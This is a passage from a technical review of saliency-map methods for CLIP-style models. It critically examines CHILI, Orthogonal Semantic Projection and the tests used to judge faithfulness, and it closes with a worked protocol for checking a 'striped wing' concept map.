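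2. Give each head a weight according to how well its maps overlap outlined concepts in a set of probing images.
3. Multiply each filtered map by its head's weight and add up the results.

The weight is

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}(m_{l,h},\,G)}\big]$$

where $m_{l,h}$ marks the cells above the filtered map's own mean, $G$ is the outline that goes with the probing image, IoU is their overlap and $\alpha$ is a setting. The filtered map then splits into an object part, $w_{l,h}\,f(A_{l,h})$, and a context part, $(1-w_{l,h})\,f(A_{l,h})$. Summing each part over all heads and patches gives an object score and a context score.

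Suppose $\alpha = 2$, one head's maps always overlap the outlines by 0.5, and another's always overlap them by 0.05. Their weights are then about 0.63 and 0.10. If the heads contribute 0.10 and 0.12 to the "striped wing" score, the object score is 0.063 + 0.012 = 0.075, and the remaining 0.145 is assigned to context.

Kazmierczak and colleagues define the object part as whatever overlaps the concept's outline. But the weight applies to a whole head, regardless of where its map is bright. If the wing is out of the frame and the first head contributes 0.08 from the bird's face instead, the object score only falls to about 0.062, because the weight is fixed and doesn't change when the head responds to something else.

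The detection results are modest, as this would suggest. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well several scores distinguish photographs that show the part from photographs of the same class that don't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0.6 means that the photograph with the part scores higher in 60% of pairs containing one of each.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, unweighted | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
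| Bright spots removed by the filter | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI object score | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that identifies and corrects individual attention heads. CHILI beats it on two datasets and ties with it on CUB, but CHILI's best score is only 0.596, too low to rely on for telling whether a particular photograph shows a tail. Errors in the CUB labels may lower every CUB score, so CHILI could be somewhat better on that dataset than its score indicates.

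CHILI's maps also improve slightly. For parts in ImageNet, overlap with the outlines rises from 46.17% with the unweighted heads to 47.74%, and for whole objects it rises by about three points. The paper's text reports gains of 8.5 points of overlap over Grad-CAM and 19.6 points of average precision over attention rollout, but its table shows the first as a gain in pixel accuracy and the second as a gain in overlap. Some improvement is expected because CHILI chooses its weights for overlap with outlines.

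Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the object score in place of the CLIP score in a concept bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the CLIP score | Accuracy with the object score |
|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 65.05% | 64.90% |

They take the tiny loss on CUB as a sign that evidence from the object dominates there. The detection results suggest another explanation. An object score that barely responds to whether a part is visible probably still indicates the species, which is all the classifier needs. A score that tracked visible parts might reduce accuracy more.

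CHILI has the advantage that its object map adds up to the object score, which the new bottleneck uses. The map therefore describes a number that the prediction depends on, even when that number is wrong. It would be an incomplete explanation of the original CLIP score because it leaves out the context by design.

### How the "dog" map gets into the "cat" map

The text-side explanation starts from two text embeddings of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them. The "cat" embedding splits into a part along "dog" and a part perpendicular to it:

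$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; t_{\text{dog}} + t_{\perp}$$

Let $M(t)$ be the saliency map for a text embedding $t$. If the map is linear in $t$, it splits in the same way:

$$M(t_{\text{cat}}) = \cos\theta\; M(t_{\text{dog}}) + M(t_{\perp})$$

The "cat" map therefore contains $\cos\theta$ times the "dog" map. Bilgiç and colleagues call this linear semantic leakage and call the first term the ghost signal. When the image contains several objects, the map for an absent object contains a weighted sum of the maps for all the objects present.

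Across all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, Bilgiç and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.10. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports cosines of around 0.25 between the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and their correct labels. So two arbitrary class names are typically closer to each other than a photograph is to its correct label.

Most of this similarity probably has little to do with meaning. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, showed that CLIP's text embeddings lie around a point far from the origin. On COCO captions, the length of the average embedding was 1.03 times the spread around it. By a rough calculation, two unrelated captions would have a cosine of about $1.03^2/(1.03^2+1) \approx 0.51$ from the shared average alone. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower average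 similarity, about 0.3, among COCO's captions or among its images, which drops to zero once the average embedding is subtracted.

*Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on concept explanations for black-box models, writes out what the shared averages do to the score. Let $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and $\mu_{\text{img}}$ be the average text and image embeddings, and let $v_{\text{dog}}$ and $v_x$ be what is specific to the word "dog" and to image $x$. Before normalization, the similarity is

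$$(\mu_{\text{text}} + v_{\text{dog}})\cdot(\mu_{\text{img}} + v_x) = v_{\text{dog}}\cdot v_x + v_{\text{dog}}\cdot\mu_{\text{img}} + \mu_{\text{text}}\cdot\mu_{\text{img}} + \mu_{\text{text}}\cdot v_x$$

Only $v_{\text{dog}}\cdot v_x$ compares "dog" with the image. The last term, $\mu_{\text{text}}\cdot v_x$, depends on the image but is the same for every prompt. If we split the image embedding into patches, this term adds the same map to every prompt's map.

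This is consistent with an earlier finding by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, that CLIP's maps for real labels closely resembled its map for an empty string. Their method, CLIP Surgery, subtracts the features that many labels share, with more weight on the labels that score highest for the image. On photographs from PASCAL Context, changes to the attention layers raised overlap from 15.8% to 43.5%, and the subtraction then raised it to 46.3%.

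Leakage is a weaker explanation than the formula suggests. The split into two terms holds for any pair of embeddings, and the second term can be negative where the first is positive. For example, if a patch on the dog scores 0.5 for "dog" and −0.3 for $t_\perp$, and the cosine is 0.6, the total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, so there is no leakage at that patch.

Bilgiç and colleagues took pairs of concepts, one present in the image and one absent, and correlated the cosine similarity of their names' text embeddings with the brightness of the map for the absent concept. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for Chefer's method to 0.35 for Grad-CAM. They are statistically significant, but the similarity of the names accounts for only about 3% to 12% of the variation in brightness. This doesn't support the paper's claim that the text embeddings alone can predict how severe the hallucination will be.

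### What rescaling hides

Even a ghost signal is weaker than the real one, so a user could often spot it by its brightness. Most methods remove that clue by rescaling every map to its own maximum. Take three patches of a dog photograph, a cosine of 0.6 between "cat" and "dog", and small values of 0.040, 0.016 and 0.032 for the perpendicular part:

| Patch | "Dog" map | "Cat" map | "Cat" map, rescaled |
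|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Dog's body | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The "cat" map is about a third dimmer than the "dog" map before rescaling, but the two look almost the same afterwards. A fixed brightness range, like the one in Visual-TCAV, would keep the difference visible without changing the prompt or the model.

### Orthogonal Semantic Projection

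Bilgiç and colleagues remove the overlap from the text embedding before computing the map. Their method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), needs a dictionary of distractors, which are other concepts that might be confused with the target. In their main version, a language model writes 40 of them for each class: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The user drops any distractor that is too close to the target, then proceeds as follows:

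1. Start with the target's embedding as the residual $r$.
2. Pick the distractor whose embedding has the largest inner product with $r$, ignoring the sign.
3. Subtract from the target everything that the distractors picked so far can account for, by projecting it onto their span. The result is the new $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then rescale $r$ to length 1 and use it in place of the text embedding.

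If "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), one round reduces the "cat" query to (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The query's inner product with a dog patch with features (5, 0) falls from 3 to 0. Its inner product with a cat patch with features (3, 4) falls from 5 to 4 and no longer includes evidence from features that cats share with dogs.

OSP maps need a common brightness range as much as the original methods' maps do. In the example with three patches, the new "cat" map has the values 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04. Rescaling it to its own maximum gives 1.00, 0.40 and 0.80, which looks like a strong response to "cat" even though the original values are all close to zero.

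The main test used the photographs in ImageNet-Segmentation. For each one, Bilgiç and colleagues made a map for the object in the picture and a map for a randomly chosen absent class, and measured how much each overlapped the outline. High overlap is good for the present class and bad for the absent one. These are the results on CLIP, before and after OSP:

| Method | Overlap, present class | Overlap, absent class | AUC |
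|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.7% → 51.4% | 33.8% → 34.2% | 65.4 → 71.8 |
| LeGrad | 58.7% → 61.3% | 40.9% → 40.7% | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Chefer's method | 48.7% → 51.3% | 44.9% → 43.0% | 77.6 → 80.1 |

Before OSP was applied, the map that Chefer's method produced for a random class absent from the image covered the object almost as well as its map for the correct class did.

OSP widens the gap between present and absent classes for all three methods, but mostly by improving the maps for present classes. Overlap for absent classes clearly falls only with Chefer's method. Bilgiç and colleagues tested nine combinations of method and model, including SigLIP and an image generator. On average, overlap rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for present classes and from 40.1% to 40.3% for absent ones. Overlap for absent classes rose in four of the nine combinations, by up to 3.3 points. On COCO, the average for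 absent classes rose by 1.4 points.

The AUC can rise even if the map for the absent object stays as bright as before, because a sharper map of the present object can also raise it. Bilgiç and colleagues pool the pixels from each photograph's two maps and measure how well brightness separates positives from negatives. The positives are the object's pixels in the map for the present class, and all other pixels in both maps are negatives.

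Small differences here also warrant caution because Bilgiç and colleagues chose each method's settings by a search on 20 samples, and the search objective included the gap between present and absent prompts. The settings include the brightness threshold that turns a map into an outline, so tuning it could account for some of the gain in overlap. Average precision doesn't depend on a single threshold, and it also improved for present classes (by 4.9 points for Grad-CAM and 3.3 for LeGrad), so the better localization is probably real.

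The results for absent classes are less certain. In the experiment with a different dictionary, the overlap for Chefer's method *before* OSP was 51.9% instead of 44.9%, although that figure shouldn't depend on the dictionary. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than any effect on absent classes in the table.

Choosing the absent class at random also makes the test easier than the problem that motivated it. A random ImageNet class is rarely as similar to the correct class as "cat" is to "dog", let alone as similar as "striped wing" is to "plain wing".

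It isn't clear how much of the benefit requires a specialized dictionary. With LeGrad on CLIP, a dictionary of three distractors raised the AUC from 79.6 to 81.7, while five distractors raised it to 82.2 and 80 distractors to 81.4. The embeddings of any few names contain the average embedding that all names share, so projecting them out removes much of that average. Subtracting the average directly, as *Hide and Seek* does, might work about as well without a dictionary. Bilgiç and colleagues don't report that comparison.

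A test on object parts in PartImageNet++ combined both remedies. With at most four distractors per category, OSP raised overlap from 48.3% to 52.1% for LeGrad and from 43.4% to 51.1% for CHILI. This suggests that correcting the text helps even after correcting the image side. However, the test measured how well the maps match outlined parts, not what happens when a part is missing.

### The study with 200 people

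Bilgiç and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret the maps. They took 50 photographs with at least two kinds of object and made 1,500 maps, covering two present objects and one absent one per photograph, using five methods with and without OSP. Each of the 200 participants saw 31 of the maps but not the prompts, and for each map chose whether the model was focusing on the first present object, the second or neither.

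People answered more accurately with OSP and reported more confidence in their answers and more trust in the maps. The effect on accuracy was statistically significant (F = 149.8, p < 0.001) and held across levels of education and AI expertise.

The dictionaries in this study contained only the two present objects and the absent one, so for the "horse" map, the method could remove "dog" directly. This is a fair test for someone who already knows which objects might be confused. Someone auditing a model usually doesn't have such a short list, and a list from a language model may omit whatever causes the confusion.

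The task also tested only whether people could match a map to its prompt, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The guarantee that OSP removes ghost signals requires the map to be linear in the text embedding. Grad-CAM, LeGrad and Chefer's method set negative values to zero, which is nonlinear. The proof for LeGrad leaves out that step. Chefer's method is also nonlinear because it multiplies matrices from successive layers. If every layer's relevance for "cat" is 0.6 times its relevance for "dog", the part of the map that comes from multiplying two layers' matrices is 0.36 times as strong for "cat", rather than 0.6.

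Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge that the linearity is approximate, but argue that OSP changes the text embedding so little that the approximation holds. In the example above, the new "cat" query is 0.63 from the old one, while "dog" is 0.89 from it. That isn't a small change, and removing more distractors moves the query further. Their main settings for Grad-CAM and LeGrad remove more than 25 distractors.

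The claim that ghost signals vanish "by construction" is too strong for these methods. The formula still gives a reason to expect maps to overlap, and the method may work even without exact linearity.

A more basic objection is that the new query changes the score being explained. Suppose a dog photograph has an embedding whose components along the two axes of the example are 0.25 and 0.03. Its "cat" score is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.174, and its score with the new query is 0.03. If a concept bottleneck receives 0.174, a nearly blank map of the 0.03 doesn't show why the model made its mistake. The ordinary "cat" map would have shown that the score came from the dog.

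Bilgiç and colleagues checked the new maps against the original text by blurring or revealing pixels in the order of the map and measuring CLIP's classification. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores rose from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and from 5.22 to 5.68 for Chefer's method, and stayed the same for LeGrad, so the projection did no harm on this test. But classification depends on how much better one class matches than the others, which is close to what the new query measures. The result is weaker evidence about the raw score for a single concept, and no evidence about prompts for absent concepts.

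One way to avoid the objection is to use the new query in the model as well as in the map, as CHILI does with its object score. Bilgiç and colleagues suggest OSP for explaining bottleneck concepts but don't report a bottleneck that uses it. For an unmodified model, drawing both maps makes sense, because a region that is bright in the ordinary map and dark in the new one supports the score through features that the concept shares with the distractors.

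### A faithful map of a wrong score

When a saliency map highlights part of an image for a concept that is absent, the map is often correctly showing what led the model to a wrong score. For example, a map for "wolf" may highlight snow because the classifier relied on the snow. Bilgiç and colleagues instead treat such maps as failures of the explanation.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) uses such maps to trace words that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly associated with photographs from COCO. The map for "snowboard" marked regions that looked like a surfboard, and small background details accounted for a false "traffic light" and a false "cup". These are selected examples, but they suggest things a developer could check, such as whether the model needs more training images of surfboards.

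Both remedies are also limited in what they can correct. Projecting "dog" out of "cat" removes the overlap between the two names, but if CLIP learned to match "long tail" with the heads of long-tailed birds, that association remains after the projection. CHILI can reduce the weight of attention heads that usually respond to context, but an attention head that usually marks birds keeps its weight even when the tail is missing.

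Other researchers train the bottleneck to tie its concepts to places in the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* argues that bottlenecks built without human concept labels often miss small parts such as a beak, so it compares concepts with patches of the image instead of the whole. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds location into the model and reports more faithful maps at competitive accuracy. This training addresses the "long tail" problem more directly, since it changes the score that the classifier uses. But it also produces a different model, whose maps can't explain the mistakes of a CLIP bottleneck already in use.

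## Testing a concept map before relying on it

A map for "tail" can strongly highlight a region even when the tail is out of the frame, and it can look just like a good map, so users need checks that don't depend on appearance. The easiest check is to test whether the map depends on the model at all.

### Randomizing the model

An edge detector uses no trained model, but its outlines of the objects in a photograph can look a lot like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect saliency methods whose maps also don't depend on the trained model.

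"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a parameter test, which compares a network's maps before and after its weights are replaced with random numbers. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the replacement began at the output and moved back through the network in 17 stages. The paper's label test compares maps from a network trained on the real labels with maps from a copy trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

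Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel by a gradient, so a black background pixel gives zero whatever the gradient is.

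The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure used to compare maps. Under structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. Coarse, smooth maps may score high on this measure regardless, so a signed rank correlation seems the better choice.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a random network's map may highlight mostly that object, and so may a correct map of the trained network. The two maps then match even if the method is sound.

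One study used tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It did equally well on images of a digit with an added shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

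They compared only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, mostly by showing example maps. Even so, their results make it hard to justify rejecting a method for one failure on ordinary photographs. Guided backpropagation may still be unreliable for concepts, because its maps barely changed with the target class in tests by Khakzar and colleagues.

Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence too. Grad-CAM passes because new weights change its channel weights and feature maps. But it still averages the gradients, so it can highlight a location that lowered the score. HiResCAM is proven to avoid this error only for certain networks. Even random noise would pass if its seed came from the model's weights, so passing is at best a necessary condition for a reliable map.

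For a CLIP map of "striped wing", a user can keep the text embedding fixed and randomize the image encoder from the last layer backwards. The label test would require retraining CLIP on shuffled captions, which few users have the compute to do. The test takes little compute for a concept vector, because the user only has to shuffle which example images count as "striped wing", refit the vector and redraw the map.

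### Removing what the map highlights

Deletion tests remove the brightest patches first to measure whether the model needs them. Insertion tests add patches in the same order to a blank or blurred image to measure whether they are enough. In both, the user records the target score after each step.

The usual summary is the area under the curve. With $n$ equal steps and scores $s_0, \dots, s_n$, it is

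$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + \dots + s_{n-1} + \frac{s_n}{2}\Big)$$

Take a photograph with four patches and a CLIP score of 0.28 for "striped wing". One map ranks the patches wing, head, branch, sky, and another ranks the head first and the wing second. The last column removes the first map's patches in reverse order:

| Patches removed | Wing first | Head first | Reverse of "wing first" |
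|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Area | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| Area, rescaled scores | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The wing-first map is better because its deletion area is lower, but the difference looks tiny in the raw areas. A blank image already scores 0.16 because CLIP embeddings share a large common component. The last row rescales the scores so that the blank image scores 0 and the full photograph scores 1, much as Gong and colleagues do with the likelihood of an answer. This rescaling makes no sense if the photograph scores no higher than the blank image, which can easily happen when the concept is absent.

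Removing regions in reverse order, from least to most important, is also useful. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports accuracy for both orders. Both damage the image, so a wide gap between the two accuracy curves shows that the ranking matters.

### What a blanked patch does to the model

As Wang and colleagues warn, the score may fall because the image is damaged. A grey square is an unusual input with hard edges, and a vision transformer still turns it into a token that other tokens can attend to. For "striped wing", a scattered pattern of grey squares could also look striped and raise the score. Leaving the tokens out of the transformer's sequence avoids the grey squares, but CLIP was not trained on incomplete sequences either.

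These effects grow as more of the image is removed. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization* therefore reports deletion and insertion only for the first 10%, 20% and 30%. Comparing the results with those for a random region of the same size is another safeguard, because blanking that region causes similar damage without targeting the evidence.

*AnswerMap* (2026) includes this control in a test of models that answer questions in words. Its own method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. To test a map, the experimenters greyed out its brightest 8 of 64 cells and counted how many of the model's correct answers changed. The model was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model:

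| Region removed | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blur | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Chefer's method | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 33.2% | 32.7% | 8.8% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Random region outside all the maps | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Damage to the image explains little of the effect, since removing cells outside all the maps changed only about 3% of answers, and blurring cells gave nearly the same results as greying them out. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small for a test with 400 questions. TextVQA is also a favourable case because its questions are about writing in the picture, so any map that finds the right writing will do well. A score for a concept like "striped wing", however, may depend on something other than the wing.

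On TextVQA, attention rollout does only slightly better than a random region, and on GQA it does slightly worse. TAM clearly beats rollout on both. In the test by Gong and colleagues, rollout did better than TAM once 30% of the pixels were removed. The tests differ in their models, tasks and amounts removed, so a good result in one removal test doesn't show that a method is faithful in general.

Areas under insertion and deletion curves are rarely comparable across papers because other test choices vary as well. *GLIMPSE* (2025) starts insertion from a blurred image rather than a blank one. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps the model's whole response fixed, including its reasoning, and removes either image tokens alone or image and text tokens together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) uses insertion as its main measure for photographs that CLIP classifies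 correctly and treats deletion as secondary.

A deletion test can also miss redundant evidence. If either of two visible wings is enough for the score, covering one doesn't change it. An insertion test would show that one wing is enough, so it makes sense to run both tests.

Synthetic images avoid some of the damage, so Elisha and colleagues used FunnyBirds, whose experiments change whole parts such as the beak or tail in a controlled way. On 500 images, ConEx scored 0.64 for marking only the important parts, compared with 0.56 for Grad-CAM. The classifier had learned to recognize synthetic birds, so the result is only indirect evidence about photographs.

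### Removing and retraining

Another way to handle unusual inputs is to train a model on them. Remove-and-retrain, which Srinivas and Fleuret used for FullGrad, blanks the image regions that are brightest in the saliency map, trains a new model on the resulting images, and measures how far its accuracy falls.

The new model can learn other cues, a known weakness of the test that is serious for concepts. Suppose a bottleneck model predicts "striped wing" from the wing, and its training labels are the same for every bird of a species. A new model trained on images with the wings blanked out can recognize the species from the head and predict the label almost as well. Accuracy hardly falls, even though the map of the original model was right. The shape of a blanked region can also reveal what it covered.

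Retraining CLIP for every attribution method is unrealistic, but retraining a small concept classifier on CLIP's features is practical. The result measures how much information about the concept the highlighted regions contain across a dataset, but it doesn't test the map of an individual photograph.

### Which score to track for a concept

Most removal tests on CLIP-type models track the score for a class or a caption. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, reports areas under the curve for ImageNet classes and for image-caption matching. A map of "striped wing", however, explains the "striped wing" score, so a removal test should track that score first.

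The class score alone can be a poor test of a concept map. Elisha and colleagues did not compare their combined map directly with the single-concept maps of Visual-TCAV because no single concept should account for a whole prediction. Their removal test instead hides or reveals the regions of several concepts in order of importance and tracks the class score. This tests whether the concepts are ranked correctly, but not whether any one map is accurate. On ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.2 for insertion and 8.7 for deletion, compared with 48.2 and 9.6 for the best competitor.

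In a concept bottleneck, the class depends on the concept scores, so it is worth tracking both:

| Concept score | Class score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The region supports the concept and the class |
| Falls | Unchanged | The concept is detected there but has little effect on the class |
| Unchanged | Falls | The region affects the class through other concepts |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The map is wrong, or other regions contain the same evidence |

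With a linear final layer, the user can calculate how much each concept contributes to a change in the class score. For example, the class score might be $y = 2c_1 - c_2$, where $c_1$ is "striped wing" and $c_2$ is "red beak". If covering the wing lowers $c_1$ from 0.28 to 0.20 and $c_2$ from 0.22 to 0.21, the class score changes by $2(-0.08) - (-0.01) = -0.15$. "Striped wing" contributes −0.16 and "red beak" contributes +0.01.

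Covering the wing doesn't show that the stripes mattered, because it also hides the wing's shape and colour. Editing the photograph to remove only the stripes would be a more specific test. Ordinary CLIP doesn't use concept scores to compute class scores. It compares the image with "oriole" and "striped wing" separately, so a drop in one score doesn't show whether it depends on the other.

### Changing the prompt or the photograph

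Users need to test a concept map by keeping the same photograph and changing the phrase, once to another concept that is present and once to a concept that is absent. Class maps often don't need this test. The results for Orthogonal Semantic Projection show that maps for absent concepts often still cover the main object.

Bilgiç and colleagues define a hallucinated map as one that is, on average, at least as bright as the map for the object actually present. This threshold is lenient, since the map for an absent concept could be 90% as bright and still pass. The comparison should use the maps before rescaling, or a common brightness range.

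Similar maps for two present concepts are harder to judge, because the method may be too blunt or the model may use the same evidence for both. Covering parts of the photograph can separate these explanations:

| Covered | "Striped wing" score | "Red beak" score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Wing | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Head | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Here the model depends on different parts of the image for the two phrases. If both maps highlight the whole bird equally, the method has failed to show that difference. If covering the head had lowered both scores sharply and covering the wing had changed neither, two identical maps highlighting the head would have been correct.

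The user can also keep the phrase and change the photograph. For "striped wing", the best alternatives are a similar bird with plain wings and a striped-winged bird whose wings are out of the frame. *AnswerMap* uses a related control, a map made from a different photograph. Its main test compares the map with the point the model marks when asked to locate something. On RefCOCOg, a dataset of described objects, the map ranked the cell at that point above a random cell 82% of the time. The map from a different photograph did so only 48% of the time, which rules out a general bias towards the centre as the explanation.

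Agreement between AnswerMap and the model's own pointing isn't enough to show faithfulness. Both come from asking the model where something is, so they can agree even if the model used other evidence for its original answer.

### Overlap with outlined objects

Overlap with a human outline measures how well a map locates the object, so a map can score higher by leaving out background that the model relies on. Suppose CLIP's "striped wing" score depends equally on 10 cells of wing and 10 cells of reeds. A map that marks all 20 cells has an intersection-over-union of 50% with the wing's outline, because only 10 of the 20 lie inside it. A map that marks only the wing gets 100%, even though it omits half of the cells that CLIP's score depends on.

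*GLIMPSE* raises the same concern about comparing maps with human attention. Such a comparison penalizes a method that highlights valid cues people didn't look at, or that correctly shows that a model relied on the wrong region when it hallucinated.

An overlap score also needs a baseline. In Bilgiç and colleagues' tests on SigLIP, Chefer's method overlapped the main object by 37.7% when the prompt named it and by 36.7% when the prompt named something absent. Almost all of the overlap came from marking the main object regardless of the prompt. Reporting both scores would make many published results easier to interpret.

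Overlap is better evidence when the experimenter knows which part of the image determines the label. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, only the espresso could reveal the label, so a correct map of an accurate network had to mark it. A similar test for "striped wing" could paste the same wing onto many birds and backgrounds and train a small classifier to detect it. Without such a design, overlap is useful mainly when the goal is to outline wings rather than explain a score.

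### Asking people

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest human study here and covers 20 explanation methods. In it, 24 trained annotators rated explanations of 1,000 images from four datasets. The study used seven classifiers, including CLIP. Each explanation received five ratings on each of six questions, for a total of about 633,000 ratings. The questions included whether the explanation matched the annotator's own reasoning, seemed trustworthy and was easy to understand.

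Annotators preferred saliency maps to lists of bottleneck concepts on five of the six questions. The exception was whether an explanation changed when the image was strongly altered and the prediction was wrong. Maps of ResNet-50 generally got better ratings than maps of CLIP or another vision transformer, and FullGrad got the best ratings of all methods. This preference is a concern because FullGrad's maps change much less with the target than Grad-CAM's do.

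The benchmark also includes a model that predicts people's ratings from a picture of the explanation. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings on the first question, while individual annotators reached 0.84, so the predictions are not accurate enough to replace a user study. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used the model to choose the most appealing explanation for each image, the average faithfulness score was only slightly higher than the average across all methods (0.063 compared with 0.058).

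The same predicted ratings were lower for larger versions of CLIP when the method relied on activations, but not when it perturbed the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that high-norm background tokens cause the drop. They also optimized maps for predicted appeal and found that the resulting maps were large but didn't always cover the whole object, so overlap with the object may be a poor measure of human preference too.

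The more recent user studies of Orthogonal Semantic Projection and ConEx gave participants a task instead, which shows whether people can read the maps. To test faithfulness, participants would need to answer a question that depends on the model's behaviour, such as which of two regions would lower the "striped wing" score more when covered.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, found that explanations of CLIP can change while the prediction stays the same, so an unchanged prediction doesn't show that a concept map is reliable.

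### A protocol for "striped wing"

Suppose a user wants to know whether CLIP ViT-B/16 bases its "striped wing" score on the wing. The user collects 50 photographs of birds with visible striped wings, 50 of similar birds with plain wings, and 50 of striped-winged species whose wings are hidden. The target is the cosine similarity between the image and the text "striped wing of a bird". The map multiplies the actual attention in the last layer by its gradient and sums the result over heads, keeping the signs.

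The user fixes the thresholds below before looking at any maps. They are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

| Step | What to run | When to discard the map or limit its use |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The settings listed for vision transformers, plus the fill colour, the share removed and the random seeds | Discard if another person can't redraw the map from the record |
| Randomize | Replace the image encoder's weights from the last layer backwards and correlate the signed maps | Discard if the average correlation stays above 0.5 |
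| Change the phrase | Draw maps for "red beak", "plain wing" and "traffic light" on a common brightness range | Discard if "traffic light" is about as bright as "striped wing" in most photographs |
| Remove | Cover the brightest 10% of patches, once with grey and once with blur, then a random region of the same size outside them | Discard if the score falls no further than with the random region in most photographs |
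| Insert | Add the brightest 10% to a blurred image, then a random 10% | Don't call the region sufficient if the random patches restore as much of the score |
| Cover parts | Cover the wing, then an equal area of the head, and score "striped wing" and "red beak" each time | Discard if the map favours the wing but the head matters clearly more |
| Change the photograph | Compare scores and maps for visible, plain and hidden wings | Don't use the map to detect striped wings if it is equally bright for all three |
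| Check the class | If the score feeds a bottleneck, recompute the class after covering the wing | Don't use the map to explain the class if the class score stays the same |

Some failures are in the score rather than the map. Suppose the map for "striped wing" has passed its tests so far. The signed correlation after randomization is 0.1, and the map for "traffic light" is only 30% as bright. On the photographs with visible wings, covering the brightest patches lowers the score by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.01 for covering a random region.

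On the photographs with hidden wings, the average score is 0.27 instead of 0.28, and the map shifts to the head. Covering the head lowers the score by 0.07. The map still correctly shows what CLIP used, so it is worth keeping, but a high "striped wing" score does not mean CLIP has detected a striped wing.
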